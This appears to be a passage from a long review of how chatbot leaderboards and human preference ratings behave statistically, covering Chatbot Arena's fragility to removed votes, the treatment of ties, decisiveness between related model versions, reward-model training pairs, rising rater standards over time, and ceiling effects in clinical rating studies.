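| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
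| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench, judged by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The basketball result helps explain the others. Each game has a definite winner, with no annotators to disagree, yet first place in that ranking depended on 17 games out of more than 100,000. A ranking becomes this sensitive whenever its top two are nearly tied, even if the individual results are reliable.

The top two models on Chatbot Arena must have had nearly equal scores. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one surprising defeat raises its score by roughly a sixth of an Elo point, so removing two votes can reverse only a tiny lead. The finding is a good reason not to treat the order of the two GPT-4 versions as meaningful, but it doesn't mean that two votes could lift a mediocre model to the top.

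Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove by their effect on the ranking, so the effects added up. When they instead removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the effects mostly cancelled out, and the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% removed, it stayed first 97% of the time. Removing 1% at random never changed first place on any other leaderboard or in either sport.

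The percentage removed can also be misleading when the dataset is large. If two models meet n times and one has a lead that is barely significant at the 5% level, it has about 1.96√n more wins than its rival, and removing that many of its wins erases the lead. That is 196 votes out of 10,000, or 2%, but 1,960 out of a million, or 0.2%. A lead can therefore be statistically significant and still disappear after the removal of a carefully chosen fraction of a percent of the votes.

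The same reasoning applies to rankings that allow for uncertainty. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on rankings in which models with overlapping intervals can share first place. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, let another model share first place. They take this as evidence that intervals do not capture how much a ranking can depend on a few votes. But any rule with a sharp cut-off is sensitive to small changes when a model is close to the cut-off.

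A ranking's sensitivity to the removal of selected votes matters more when someone might be casting votes to manipulate it. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Confidence intervals don't account for this manipulation, because they describe random variation. An evaluator can also use the method to find the votes that most affect the ranking and check them for carelessness or fraud. But deleting votes just because they are surprising would bias the ranking, since weaker models sometimes give the better answer.

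MT-Bench was the only language-model leaderboard on which changing first place took more than 1% of the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions made it more robust. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.67%) when a language model did the judging. On Chatbot Arena, the ranking was almost as fragile with a language model judging as with humans, and nine of the model's 49,938 votes were enough to change the leader. MT-Bench also had just six models, and if its top two were further apart in quality, that alone would make their order harder to reverse.

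### Whether a tie means the models are equal

Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls their scores together. This makes sense if visitors call a tie because the models are equally good, but the results from Tang and colleagues in the first section suggest that ties often happen because the question is easy.

Suppose one model leads another by 400 points, and both correctly name the capital of France, so the visitor calls a tie. The stronger model's expected score was 0.91, but a tie counts as 0.5. With an Elo step of 10, it loses about 4 points, even though it answered correctly and the question could not have shown its advantage.

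Tang and colleagues tested whether ties help predict later votes. They went through three arena datasets in chronological order, predicting each vote from the scores so far and then updating the scores. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating the scores after every vote and once skipping the updates for ties. In both runs they still had to predict ties, and they did so whenever the two models' chances of winning were close enough.

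Ignoring ties improved accuracy for all four systems, by a relative average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry and less for the other two. The absolute gains were small. On Search Arena, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. When Tang and colleagues instead left out the same number of votes at random, accuracy barely changed, so the gain came from leaving out ties rather than from using less data.

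Ties therefore seem to carry little information about which model is better, and treating them as evidence of equality does slight harm. The experiment used scores that change after each vote, so the gain might differ under Arena's current method, which fits all votes together.

Arena also publishes a ranking that excludes tied votes. In mid-November, excluding ties removed just under a quarter of the leading models' votes and widened the gap between first and tenth place from 29 points to 36. The order hardly changed, and the first eight models kept their places. The leaders were no easier to separate, because the intervals widened too. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval grew from ±10 to ±13, while its lead over Gemini 4 Argon shrank from 4 points to 3.

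### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts for random variation in which votes are collected, assuming that the mix of prompts and visitors stays the same. A different mix can change the order of the models by more than the interval indicates. On creative-writing prompts, Arena ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,525 points and Muse Wonder twelfth with 1,488, a gap that implies Claude Fable 5.2 would win 55.3% of matchups between the two. In the overall ranking, Muse Wonder is 10 points ahead. On software prompts, which account for a third of all votes, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by one point.

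No single mix of prompts is correct, and Arena's mix changes. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and in May it began counting the votes from these comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the new votes involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding. In these votes, visitors also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for both biases, neither of which the intervals would have revealed.

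The voters choose to visit the site and may differ from the people who will use a model at work. Some vote many times, and Huang and colleagues point out that this violates the assumption of independent votes behind the intervals. Voters may also reward style in addition to substance, which is a separate validity problem that the intervals don't measure.

The selection of models is another source of error. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) began the study behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* after they submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that it appeared in fewer comparisons than proprietary models did. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, they say they asked Arena's organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that a few companies were privately testing several variants of a model, and that only some companies knew they could. Arena published a policy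 on testing the following month.

Private testing can inflate a score even if every vote is honest. With 1,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 10 points. If a company tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. This is more than the 11 points that separated third place from tenth in November 2026. The published interval would not reflect this error, because it is calculated as if the winning variant were the only one tested.

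Under the April 2026 policy, Arena lets every company test several variants before release, subject to the site's capacity. It labels the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. A variant may be chosen partly because it was lucky in its test votes, and new votes should correct the resulting inflation as they accumulate. They do not correct for real differences between the variants. A company that tests ten variants will tend to release the one that Arena's visitors like best, and it can use the data it receives from the test conversations to adapt later models to the same visitors.

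## Two versions of one model: more ties, but clearer verdicts

When a company asks people to compare variants of a model to decide which to release, the variants often write nearly the same answer. Two papers seem to disagree about such comparisons. *Compare without Despair* argues that preferences become arbitrary when people can hardly tell two models' outputs apart. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* analyzed a log of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that people choose between versions of one model more decisively than the models' scores predict.

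### Measuring how distinguishable two models are

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. An annotator's preference can therefore depend on which answers the evaluator happened to sample. Separability, the measure in *Compare without Despair*, estimates this risk for a single prompt:

1. Sample five answers from each model.
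2. For each model, average the similarity between its own answers.
3. Average the similarity over the 25 pairs that contain one answer from each model.
4. Subtract the average in step 3 from the higher of the two averages in step 2.

A program scores similarity from 0 to 1, usually with a version of BERTScore that also accounts for length. Suppose A's answers have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another, B's have 0.7, and the average between A's and B's is 0.3. Separability is 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6. If all ten answers are near-paraphrases, with averages of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85, separability is only 0.05. It is also 0.05 if each model's answers vary widely, with averages of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35, because no single answer is typical of its model.

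The researchers predicted that people would consistently prefer one model when separability was high and switch between models when it was low. They tested this with 200 news articles and dialogues. For each text, three crowd workers each compared five pairs of summaries, always from the same two models. A worker who preferred each model at least once got a consistency score of zero. Otherwise, the score was the share of the five comparisons in which the worker picked a winner.

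Most workers' sets of five verdicts were inconsistent when separability was below 0.2, but fewer than half were at around 0.4. On the news articles, workers picked the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time, though coin flips would have done so 6% of the time.

Switching may be correct, because each pair contained new summaries and A's second summary may have been worse than its first. The study also did not hold the difference in quality constant. The most separable outputs came from GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL, two models with different architectures and capabilities. Consistency rose with separability within each pair of models too, but one answer may also have been clearly better on the prompts where the answers differed most.

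### A multiplier for related models

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* does allow for the difference in quality, as measured by the models' scores. The Bradley–Terry model sets the log-odds of a win, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal to the difference between two scores. The paper adds a multiplier, k:

logit P(i beats j) = k(s_i − s_j)

Here logit P is the log-odds. If k is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If k is above 1, votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

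Before looking at the votes, the researchers labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from one lab, or unrelated. They fixed k at 1 for unrelated pairs and estimated it for the rest. When they excluded ties, k was 1.37 for versions (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from one lab (1.01 to 1.19).

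Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. The two models' results against other models implied that it would win 60.3%. The difference is about eight standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Elo scale, the larger model leads by 73 points based on results against other models, but by 105 based on the direct votes.

Correlated noise would produce this pattern under Thurstone's formula. Two versions of one model probably share many habits, such as opening with a compliment or ending with a list. A voter who dislikes those habits marks both answers down, and the dislike cancels out. If the impression each answer makes has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the two impressions is 0 for unrelated models and 0.47 for two versions of one model, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.41σ for unrelated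 models and 1.03σ for the two versions. The same difference in quality is then 1.37 times as large relative to the noise when the answers come from two versions of one model.

The researchers repeated the analysis under other assumptions and on later votes:

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| All ties kept, Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
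| Ties counted as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Prompt mix matched to unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 2025 votes, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Arena shows a new model often in the weeks just after its launch, frequently against its predecessor, and the voters in those weeks might be unusual. But in the rows on timing, unrelated models that launched within 14 days of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so timing alone does not seem to create the effect.

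The 2025 data had about a thirteenth as many votes and covered 53 newer models. The three multipliers together differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but with at least 50 decisive votes per pair, the interval for versions ran from 0.97 to 2.37, which includes 1. These results support the general pattern but don't confirm its size. Even the 2024 estimate for versions rests on only 17 pairs of models.

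### How ties can rise while verdicts become clearer

Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model and 43% between sizes of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between ties and the gap in scores. Pairs of models with more similar wording tied more often (correlations of 0.36 to 0.43), so wording may matter more than the score gap. Models close in score are often related, which might help explain why Lee found more ties among close pairs.

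A multiplier above 1 describes only decisive votes, meaning those with a winner. The table below applies these tie rates, and a k of 1.37 for two versions of one model, to 1,000 votes where the scores predict that the better model will win 60% of the decisive ones.

| Pair | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decisive votes won | Win rate with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 390 | 260 | 350 | 60.0% | 56.5% |
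| Two versions | 356 | 204 | 440 | 63.6% | 57.6% |

The better version wins fewer votes outright, but it also loses far fewer. Counting ties as half-wins hides much of this advantage because the extra ties pull the win rate towards 50%. Counting them this way lowers the ratio between the two log-odds from 1.37 to 1.17, close to the 1.19 in the actual data.

The multiplier for versions also depends on the definition of a tie. With Davidson's model, it was 1.21 when the researchers counted "both are bad" as a tie and 1.43 when they counted only plain ties. The multipliers for sizes and for models from one lab barely changed.

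### How far the two findings conflict

The papers disagree less than they appear to, because a close contest stays close even with a high multiplier. Suppose the scores give a new version a 55% chance of beating the old one, and the multiplier raises it to 57%. A worker with a 57% chance of choosing the new version in each pair would pick the same model in all five pairs 7.5% of the time, up from 6.9% at 55%. By the standard of *Compare without Despair*, nearly all such workers would still be inconsistent.

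Two outputs can also be worded similarly without being equally good. Near-copies are easy to judge if they differ in one important detail, but hard if they are paraphrases. The low-separability examples in *Compare without Despair* are mostly paraphrases.

The Arena data suggest that wording can have both effects. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of similarity in wording raised the multiplier by 12%, and once wording was accounted for, the family labels added almost nothing to the prediction. In 2024, similar formatting was the best single predictor, but the labels still improved the prediction. Similarity of meaning predicted decisiveness less well in both years.

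Part of the effect may come from combining votes on many prompts. Unrelated models have different strengths, which partly cancel out in the overall win rate. A new version of a model usually has the same strengths as the old one, so a small improvement shows more consistently. Giving each model separate scores for 20 topics did not remove the multipliers, but this is a limited test because topics are broad and Arena has few repeated votes on a single prompt.

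They looked for the effect within prompts by having four language models choose among three answers, sometimes including two from related models. If people or judges compare near-copies mainly with each other, adding a near-copy should take votes mostly from the answer it resembles. Across all prompts it did, and the log-odds of choosing the unrelated answer over the resembled one rose by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within prompts, the rise was only 0.03, and the interval included zero. Separability measures individual prompts, so the stronger result across all prompts does not directly contradict it.

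The papers do lead to different advice about how to weight votes. *Compare without Despair* proposes smaller Elo updates on prompts with low separability. Under its settings, a vote on a prompt with separability 0.2 counts for 0.46 of an ordinary vote, and one at 0.7 counts for 1.72. But if k is 1.37, a decisive vote between two evenly matched versions of one model carries 1.88 (1.37²) times as much information about the gap between their scores as a vote between unrelated models. Even after allowing for the extra ties, each vote carries about 60% more. An evaluator who discounted every comparison between similar models could therefore be underweighting some of the most useful votes.

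### When a difference is hard to notice

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a reason to expect less decisive votes between similar models. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that a judge would find after careful study, β is how strongly the judge's attention lets that difference affect the choice, and η is any habitual lean, such as towards the first answer. An even split can mean that the answers are equally good (Δ near zero) or that a serious flaw is hard to notice (β near zero).

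If near-copies are harder to tell apart, β should be smaller for them and the votes between them should be closer to even. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports the opposite in the Arena votes. This counts against the prediction but does not rule out limited attention, because β can take any value for each pair. The remaining difference may be easier to spot when two answers share most of their wording, while a subtle error in a long, fluent answer could still go unnoticed.

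Xing also tested whether one score per model could account for 15,001 decisive Arena votes. The votes contained more cyclic patterns than chance would produce (p = 0.008), although the evidence was weaker when ties were counted as half-wins (p = 0.06). This suggests that a single score per model is too simple, but it doesn't show whether related models have higher or lower multipliers.

Differences in β can put the wrong model first. In an example based on Xing's, A beats each of B and C 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B about 12 Elo points above A, because B's margin over C is much larger than A's margin over either model.

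On Arena, correcting for family relationships had a much smaller effect. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes of one model changed order. Among the leading models, though, 8 points can move a model several places.

Response times might help an evaluator tell whether a near-even vote reflects equal quality or a hidden difference. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between tilted bars. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times carried information about the size of the difference, while the choices indicated little more than which bar was closer. Comparing chatbot answers involves much more reading, so it is uncertain how well this result would carry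 over.

### Testing a new version against the old one

A lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should ask people to compare the two directly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* simulated this with its estimated multipliers, ignoring ties. The table gives the typical error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

| Decisive votes | New version against old | New version against unrelated models |
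|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The error keeps shrinking as the lab collects more direct votes, but with votes against other models, about 2.5 points of error remain however many it collects, because the Bradley–Terry prediction is too close to even. At a tie rate of 44%, the lab needs about 540 votes to get 300 decisive ones.

A higher multiplier also makes a small improvement easier to detect. If the scores imply a 52% win rate, 80% power requires about 4,900 decisive votes by the formula used earlier. A multiplier of 1.37 raises the win rate to 52.7% and lowers the requirement to about 2,600. Including ties, the totals are about 7,500 votes for unrelated models and 4,700 for two versions of one model.

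However, a direct comparison can exaggerate how much the new version will gain on a leaderboard. Llama 3 70B's 64.7% win rate over the 8B model converts to an Elo lead of 105 points, but results against other models support a lead of only 73. A lab also can't assume that the 1.37 multiplier will apply to its next release. When the researchers applied multipliers estimated from earlier votes to new models, the predictions became too one-sided, and the test could not establish that the multipliers improved the predicted odds.

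### Pairs used to train reward models

Developers also use close comparisons in training. They train a reward model, a program that learns from people's preferences to score answers, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each answer instead of each language model.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports how reward-model accuracy varied with the strength of annotators' preferences. Annotators had to choose one of two answers and say how much better it was. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen answer higher, so random guessing would get about 50%.

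| Annotator's preference | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

The low figures at the bottom may reflect unstable human choices as much as weak reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to measure the difference precisely, but the paper treated the weak preferences as unreliable and left them out of its tests.

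Weak preferences became more common as Llama 2's chat model improved, because Meta drew new pairs from the model's latest versions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also noted that pairs of high-quality answers get similar scores and are harder to distinguish. Meta experimented with training its helpfulness model to score answers further apart when the preference was strong. With the larger of two gap settings, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs but fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest.

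A later dataset records preference strength but yields a less informative test. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to compare answers from different models on a scale from −3 to +3, with no zero. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) checked how often one annotator agreed with the others when the others all favoured the same answer. Agreement was 96.35% when the others' average preference strength was at most 1.5, and 100% when it was higher.

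The perfect agreement follows from how Wang and colleagues filtered the data. They kept the three closest ratings for each pair and discarded the pair if those ratings differed by more than 2 points. If two annotators average more than 1.5, at least one of them gave a 2 or a 3. A third annotator who preferred the other response would differ from that rating by at least 3 points, so the filter would remove the pair. These figures measure agreement between people, not the accuracy of a reward model.

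Developers can still use differences in preference strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among four annotators as a sign of how strong a preference was. The resulting reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench, a standard test, than one trained with the plain Bradley–Terry formula.

Reward-model data often includes two answers sampled from the same model, which are even more closely related than answers from two versions. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* hypothesizes that people judge such pairs more decisively too. If so, a reward model that treats all pairs alike would exaggerate the differences between answers from one model. But Arena scores a language model across many prompts, while a reward model scores an answer to one prompt, so any part of the effect that comes from combining prompts would not apply to reward models.

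The researchers tested the hypothesis on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from one model. When they analysed the training and validation data separately, the multipliers were only 1.02 and 1.08, and both intervals included 1. More similar summaries also received less decisive verdicts, the reverse of the Arena pattern. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

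Training on pairs from one model can also go wrong when both answers are equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a training method that takes a model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as better. In one case the answers were "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are both correct and mean the same thing. The existing reward model had scored them 7.469 and 7.719. Using that pair trains the reward model to widen the gap, which it can do only by learning to favour one phrasing.

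## The same models judged over fifteen months: standards rise

A direct comparison needs answers from both models at once, but an evaluator often has only a new model's ratings and a score that an older model received a year ago. Comparing those scores assumes that annotators' standards stayed the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested that assumption with Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that voters had become much harder to satisfy.

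### Rejecting both answers

A vote for "both are bad" is an absolute judgement, even though the voter sees the answers side by side. A report of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) gives the example of two jokes, one less bad than the other but neither worth telling.

The researchers describe the choice with a threshold, r, which is the lowest quality a voter will accept. If q_A and q_B are the qualities the voter perceives in the two answers, the voter rejects both when

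max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter perceives a quality of 6 in A and 5 in B. With a threshold of 4, the voter chooses A. With a threshold of 7, the voter marks both as bad, even though A is still the better answer.

If the two models never change, this verdict can still become more common for three reasons. Voters may raise their thresholds. They may read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers the quality they perceive. Or the answers may get worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder prompts. The researchers call a voter "pickier" in either of the first two cases, which their data cannot distinguish.

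### Harsher verdicts, same preferences

The study covers 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models. A frozen model is either a dated version that its company publishes as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or a model with fixed, downloadable weights. The researchers compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other dates. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

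Most pairs were on the site together for only a few months, so the fifteen-month trend combines many shorter ones. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, although the later votes came on average only about five months after the earlier ones.

Those figures describe pairs of answers. If each answer in a pair has the same, independent chance of being acceptable, the share of single answers that voters would accept fell from 61% to 52%. If both answers always pass or fail together, it fell from 84.5% to 76.7%. In both cases, an unchanged model would seem to have lost 8 or 9 percentage points.

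Voters' choices between the answers were much steadier. The stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes in 2024, and its share showed no trend (0.00 points a month). Its share had fallen during the first months after May 2023, when the site had few votes on a small set of models, but it levelled off by December.

Comparisons drifted far less than absolute verdicts did, but the study does not establish that models close in quality kept the same order. The 95% interval for the change during 2024 runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, and 1.9 percentage points equals about 15 Elo points at that win rate. Eight of Arena's top ten models were within 11 Elo points of one another in November 2026. The test also left out pairs less than 20 Elo points apart, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled share.

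Pickier voters can also affect a ranking, depending on how it counts ties. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while ordinary ties barely changed. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes throughout, but the share of votes that are decisive drops from 70% to 56%, roughly the size of the fall in 2024. If the leaderboard counts each remaining vote as half a win for each model, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 to 66 Elo points. An evaluator who drops the non-decisive votes avoids this distortion but needs 8,750 comparisons instead of 7,000 to collect 4,900 decisive votes.

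### Prompts, page changes and new voters

The researchers repeated the analysis on subsets of the votes to look for other causes:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Models with fixed, downloadable weights | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
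| Votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Same network address over time | 1.90 |
| Same network address, same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First recorded vote from each address, by arrival date | 1.25 |

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the prompts became harder. The log has no prompt text, but it includes each prompt's language and length, along with a language model's tags for features such as complexity. Adjusting for all of these lowered the trend only to 1.57 points.

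However, the recorded features explain only 2% of the variation in verdicts on a given pair, so the researchers also estimated how much unrecorded features might matter. They assumed that the unrecorded features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. If recorded and unrecorded features of the prompts together explained 10% of the variation, the trend would fall to about 1 point a month. It would disappear only if they explained 23%.

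A company can also change how it serves a fixed model, for example by adding hidden instructions or a length limit. Such changes often alter answer length, so the researchers checked models whose answer length had stayed stable. The voting page also changed 56 times, but the trend persisted between changes.

The last three rows of the table concern the voters. Votes from the same address became harsher over time, even on the same pair of models, so sceptics replacing enthusiasts cannot fully explain the change. Newcomers also had higher standards. By August 2024, a first recorded vote was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023.

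The evidence on individuals is imperfect because the site identifies voters by network address. A household or office can share one address, so some of the rise within an address may come from new people using it. One person can also vote from several addresses, so some "first" votes may come from regular visitors. Only 6% of addresses were active for a month or more, though these cast 29% of the votes.

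The reason standards rose is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that people came to expect more as they used better models. But the average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line over the period, so its effect cannot be separated from the effect of anything else that changed steadily. Voters who met a strong model in one round were not harsher in the next, which suggests that if expectations do adjust, they adjust gradually.

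The data end in August 2024 and come from people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI, so standards may have risen faster or slower since then, or among other users. Relative scores can also move over time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* attributes later movements in scores partly to shifts in preference and partly to a new interface that passes each round's winning answer to the next two models as context.

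### Frozen models as a reference

Seventeen of the eighteen frozen models with the most data attracted significantly more "both are bad" votes over time. Someone tracking any one of them alone might have concluded that it was getting worse. Because the drift was largely common to all of them, the researchers could estimate it from other models and remove it:

1. Choose one frozen model and set aside every pair that includes it.
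2. Use the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much harsher voters were in each month.
3. Subtract that month's estimate from the verdicts on the chosen model.
4. Check whether the chosen model still shows a trend.

If voters reject a model's pairs 10 points more often than before, and reject the reference pairs 8 points more often, only 2 points of the increase could be specific to that model. Across the eighteen models, the correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

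The correction works because drift was similar for weak and strong models, at 1.63 points a month in the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 in the strongest. The correction is still too coarse for very small differences, since 0.19 points a month adds up to more than 2 points in a year. Frozen models also receive new prompts each month. As a stricter reference, the researchers suggest saving a set of prompts and answers for annotators to judge again in each period.

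Using the same annotators in both periods does not solve the problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examined a programme in which human reviewers scored an AI agent's work in fortnightly batches. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding differences between reviewers raised this to 16.2%. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers, which reveals whether one is stricter than the other. But if both become stricter together, their scores fall just as they would if the agent had got worse. Scoring a saved set of answers again would reveal the change, because those answers stay the same.

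### Scores from different years

An evaluator therefore cannot compare an absolute score from 2023 with one from 2024 without a common reference. Voters accepted an estimated 61% of single answers in the earlier period and 52% in the later one. At those rates, an evaluator who tested two equally good models, one in each period, with 500 independent verdicts per model would find a gap of almost three standard errors. Collecting more verdicts would only strengthen the false conclusion that the first model was better.

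Arena voters did not give ratings from 1 to 5, so applying the result to Likert scales means assuming that raters would raise their standards for every score by the same amount. A fall in acceptance from 61% to 52% corresponds to raising the threshold by 0.23 standard deviations of answer quality. Under that assumption, an average in the middle of the scale would drop by about 0.2 points. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points between models rated a year apart could then be entirely due to rising standards.

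Ratings can also drift upwards. The researchers cite a study of an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work. An evaluator without reference answers may not know whether to adjust scores up or down.

### When most answers earn the top score

Rising standards have one advantage for a public site, since they keep verdicts from bunching at the favourable end. A typical model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6% of the total. Over the same period, verdicts on unchanged pairs became 17.8 points harsher. By rough subtraction, voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time in August 2024, leaving little room to register further improvement.

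A rating scale with fixed descriptions does not adjust in this way. Once most answers fit the description of the top score, better models can't score much higher. In *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, each write 60 exam questions for trainee eye doctors. Two retinal specialists rated the questions for overall usability, with a 5 meaning that a teacher could use the question unchanged.

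Every model had a median of 5, and between 80% and 90% of its questions earned that score. No two models differed significantly. The specialists' reliability coefficient was 0.85, so disagreement between them cannot explain the lack of significant differences. The same specialists did separate some models on narrower criteria. For example, they rated Doubao's wrong answer choices as less plausible than those of the other four models, with a median of 3 against 4.

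Checking the answer keys suggested a more serious difference. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made no errors in 60 questions each, DeepSeek made two, and Qwen3-Max and Doubao made five each. Only three of Qwen3-Max's questions scored below 4 for usability, so at least two with wrong answer keys were rated as needing minor revision at most. However, the difference between five errors and none in 60 paired tasks is just short of significance (p = 0.06 by an exact test), so confirming it would take more questions.

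Ratings that bunch together for strong models may still distinguish them from a weaker group. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated answers from five models and human clinicians to 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The models' averages on eleven criteria ranged from 4.16 to 4.94 out of 5, while the clinicians' averages went as low as 2.58. The ratings clearly separated the models from the clinicians on most criteria. They mostly did not separate the models from one another, although OpenAI's o3 tended to lead. When two physicians differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower score, so the original ratings were even closer to the top of the scale.

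When scores bunch together, agreement between raters also becomes harder to interpret. In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* (Yasser, Barakat and colleagues, 2026), three surgeons rated answers about a rare thyroid cancer on scales such as "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate". The models' median scores ranged from 3.9 to 4.6. Reliability coefficients were only 0.34 to 0.44, which Yasser and colleagues attribute largely to the narrow range of scores. A statistic less affected by that range gave 0.61 to 0.73. Among the four models that the surgeons rated blind, every significant difference involved the weakest, GPT-4.1.

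A rating scale can sometimes identify the best model despite a ceiling. In *Evaluating large language models as tools for public health education on scoliosis*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine specialists to rate three models' answers to 20 questions about curvature of the spine. Claude Opus 4.6 received the maximum score of 6 in 65.6% of its ratings, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v3.2 received it in about a fifth of theirs. Claude's average of 5.53 was significantly higher than their 4.84 and 4.86, which were not distinguishable from each other. The specialists had room to rate Claude's rivals lower, but a future model could beat Claude's average by at most 0.47 points, however much better its answers were.

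LLM judges' scores can also cluster near the top of the scale, leaving little room to show differences between models. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a judge scored five models' summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they avoided invented content, and every model averaged at least 9.972 on each of three public benchmarks. The researchers discovered the problem while trying to choose a model for commercial use.

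One remedy is to add comparisons only where ratings fail to separate models. In Steigerwald and Albrecht's counselling study, two models tied for first with 73% of their subject lines rated "Good", while weaker models ranged down to 5%. The three rating categories sorted most of the models, and the assessors' rankings separated the two that tied.

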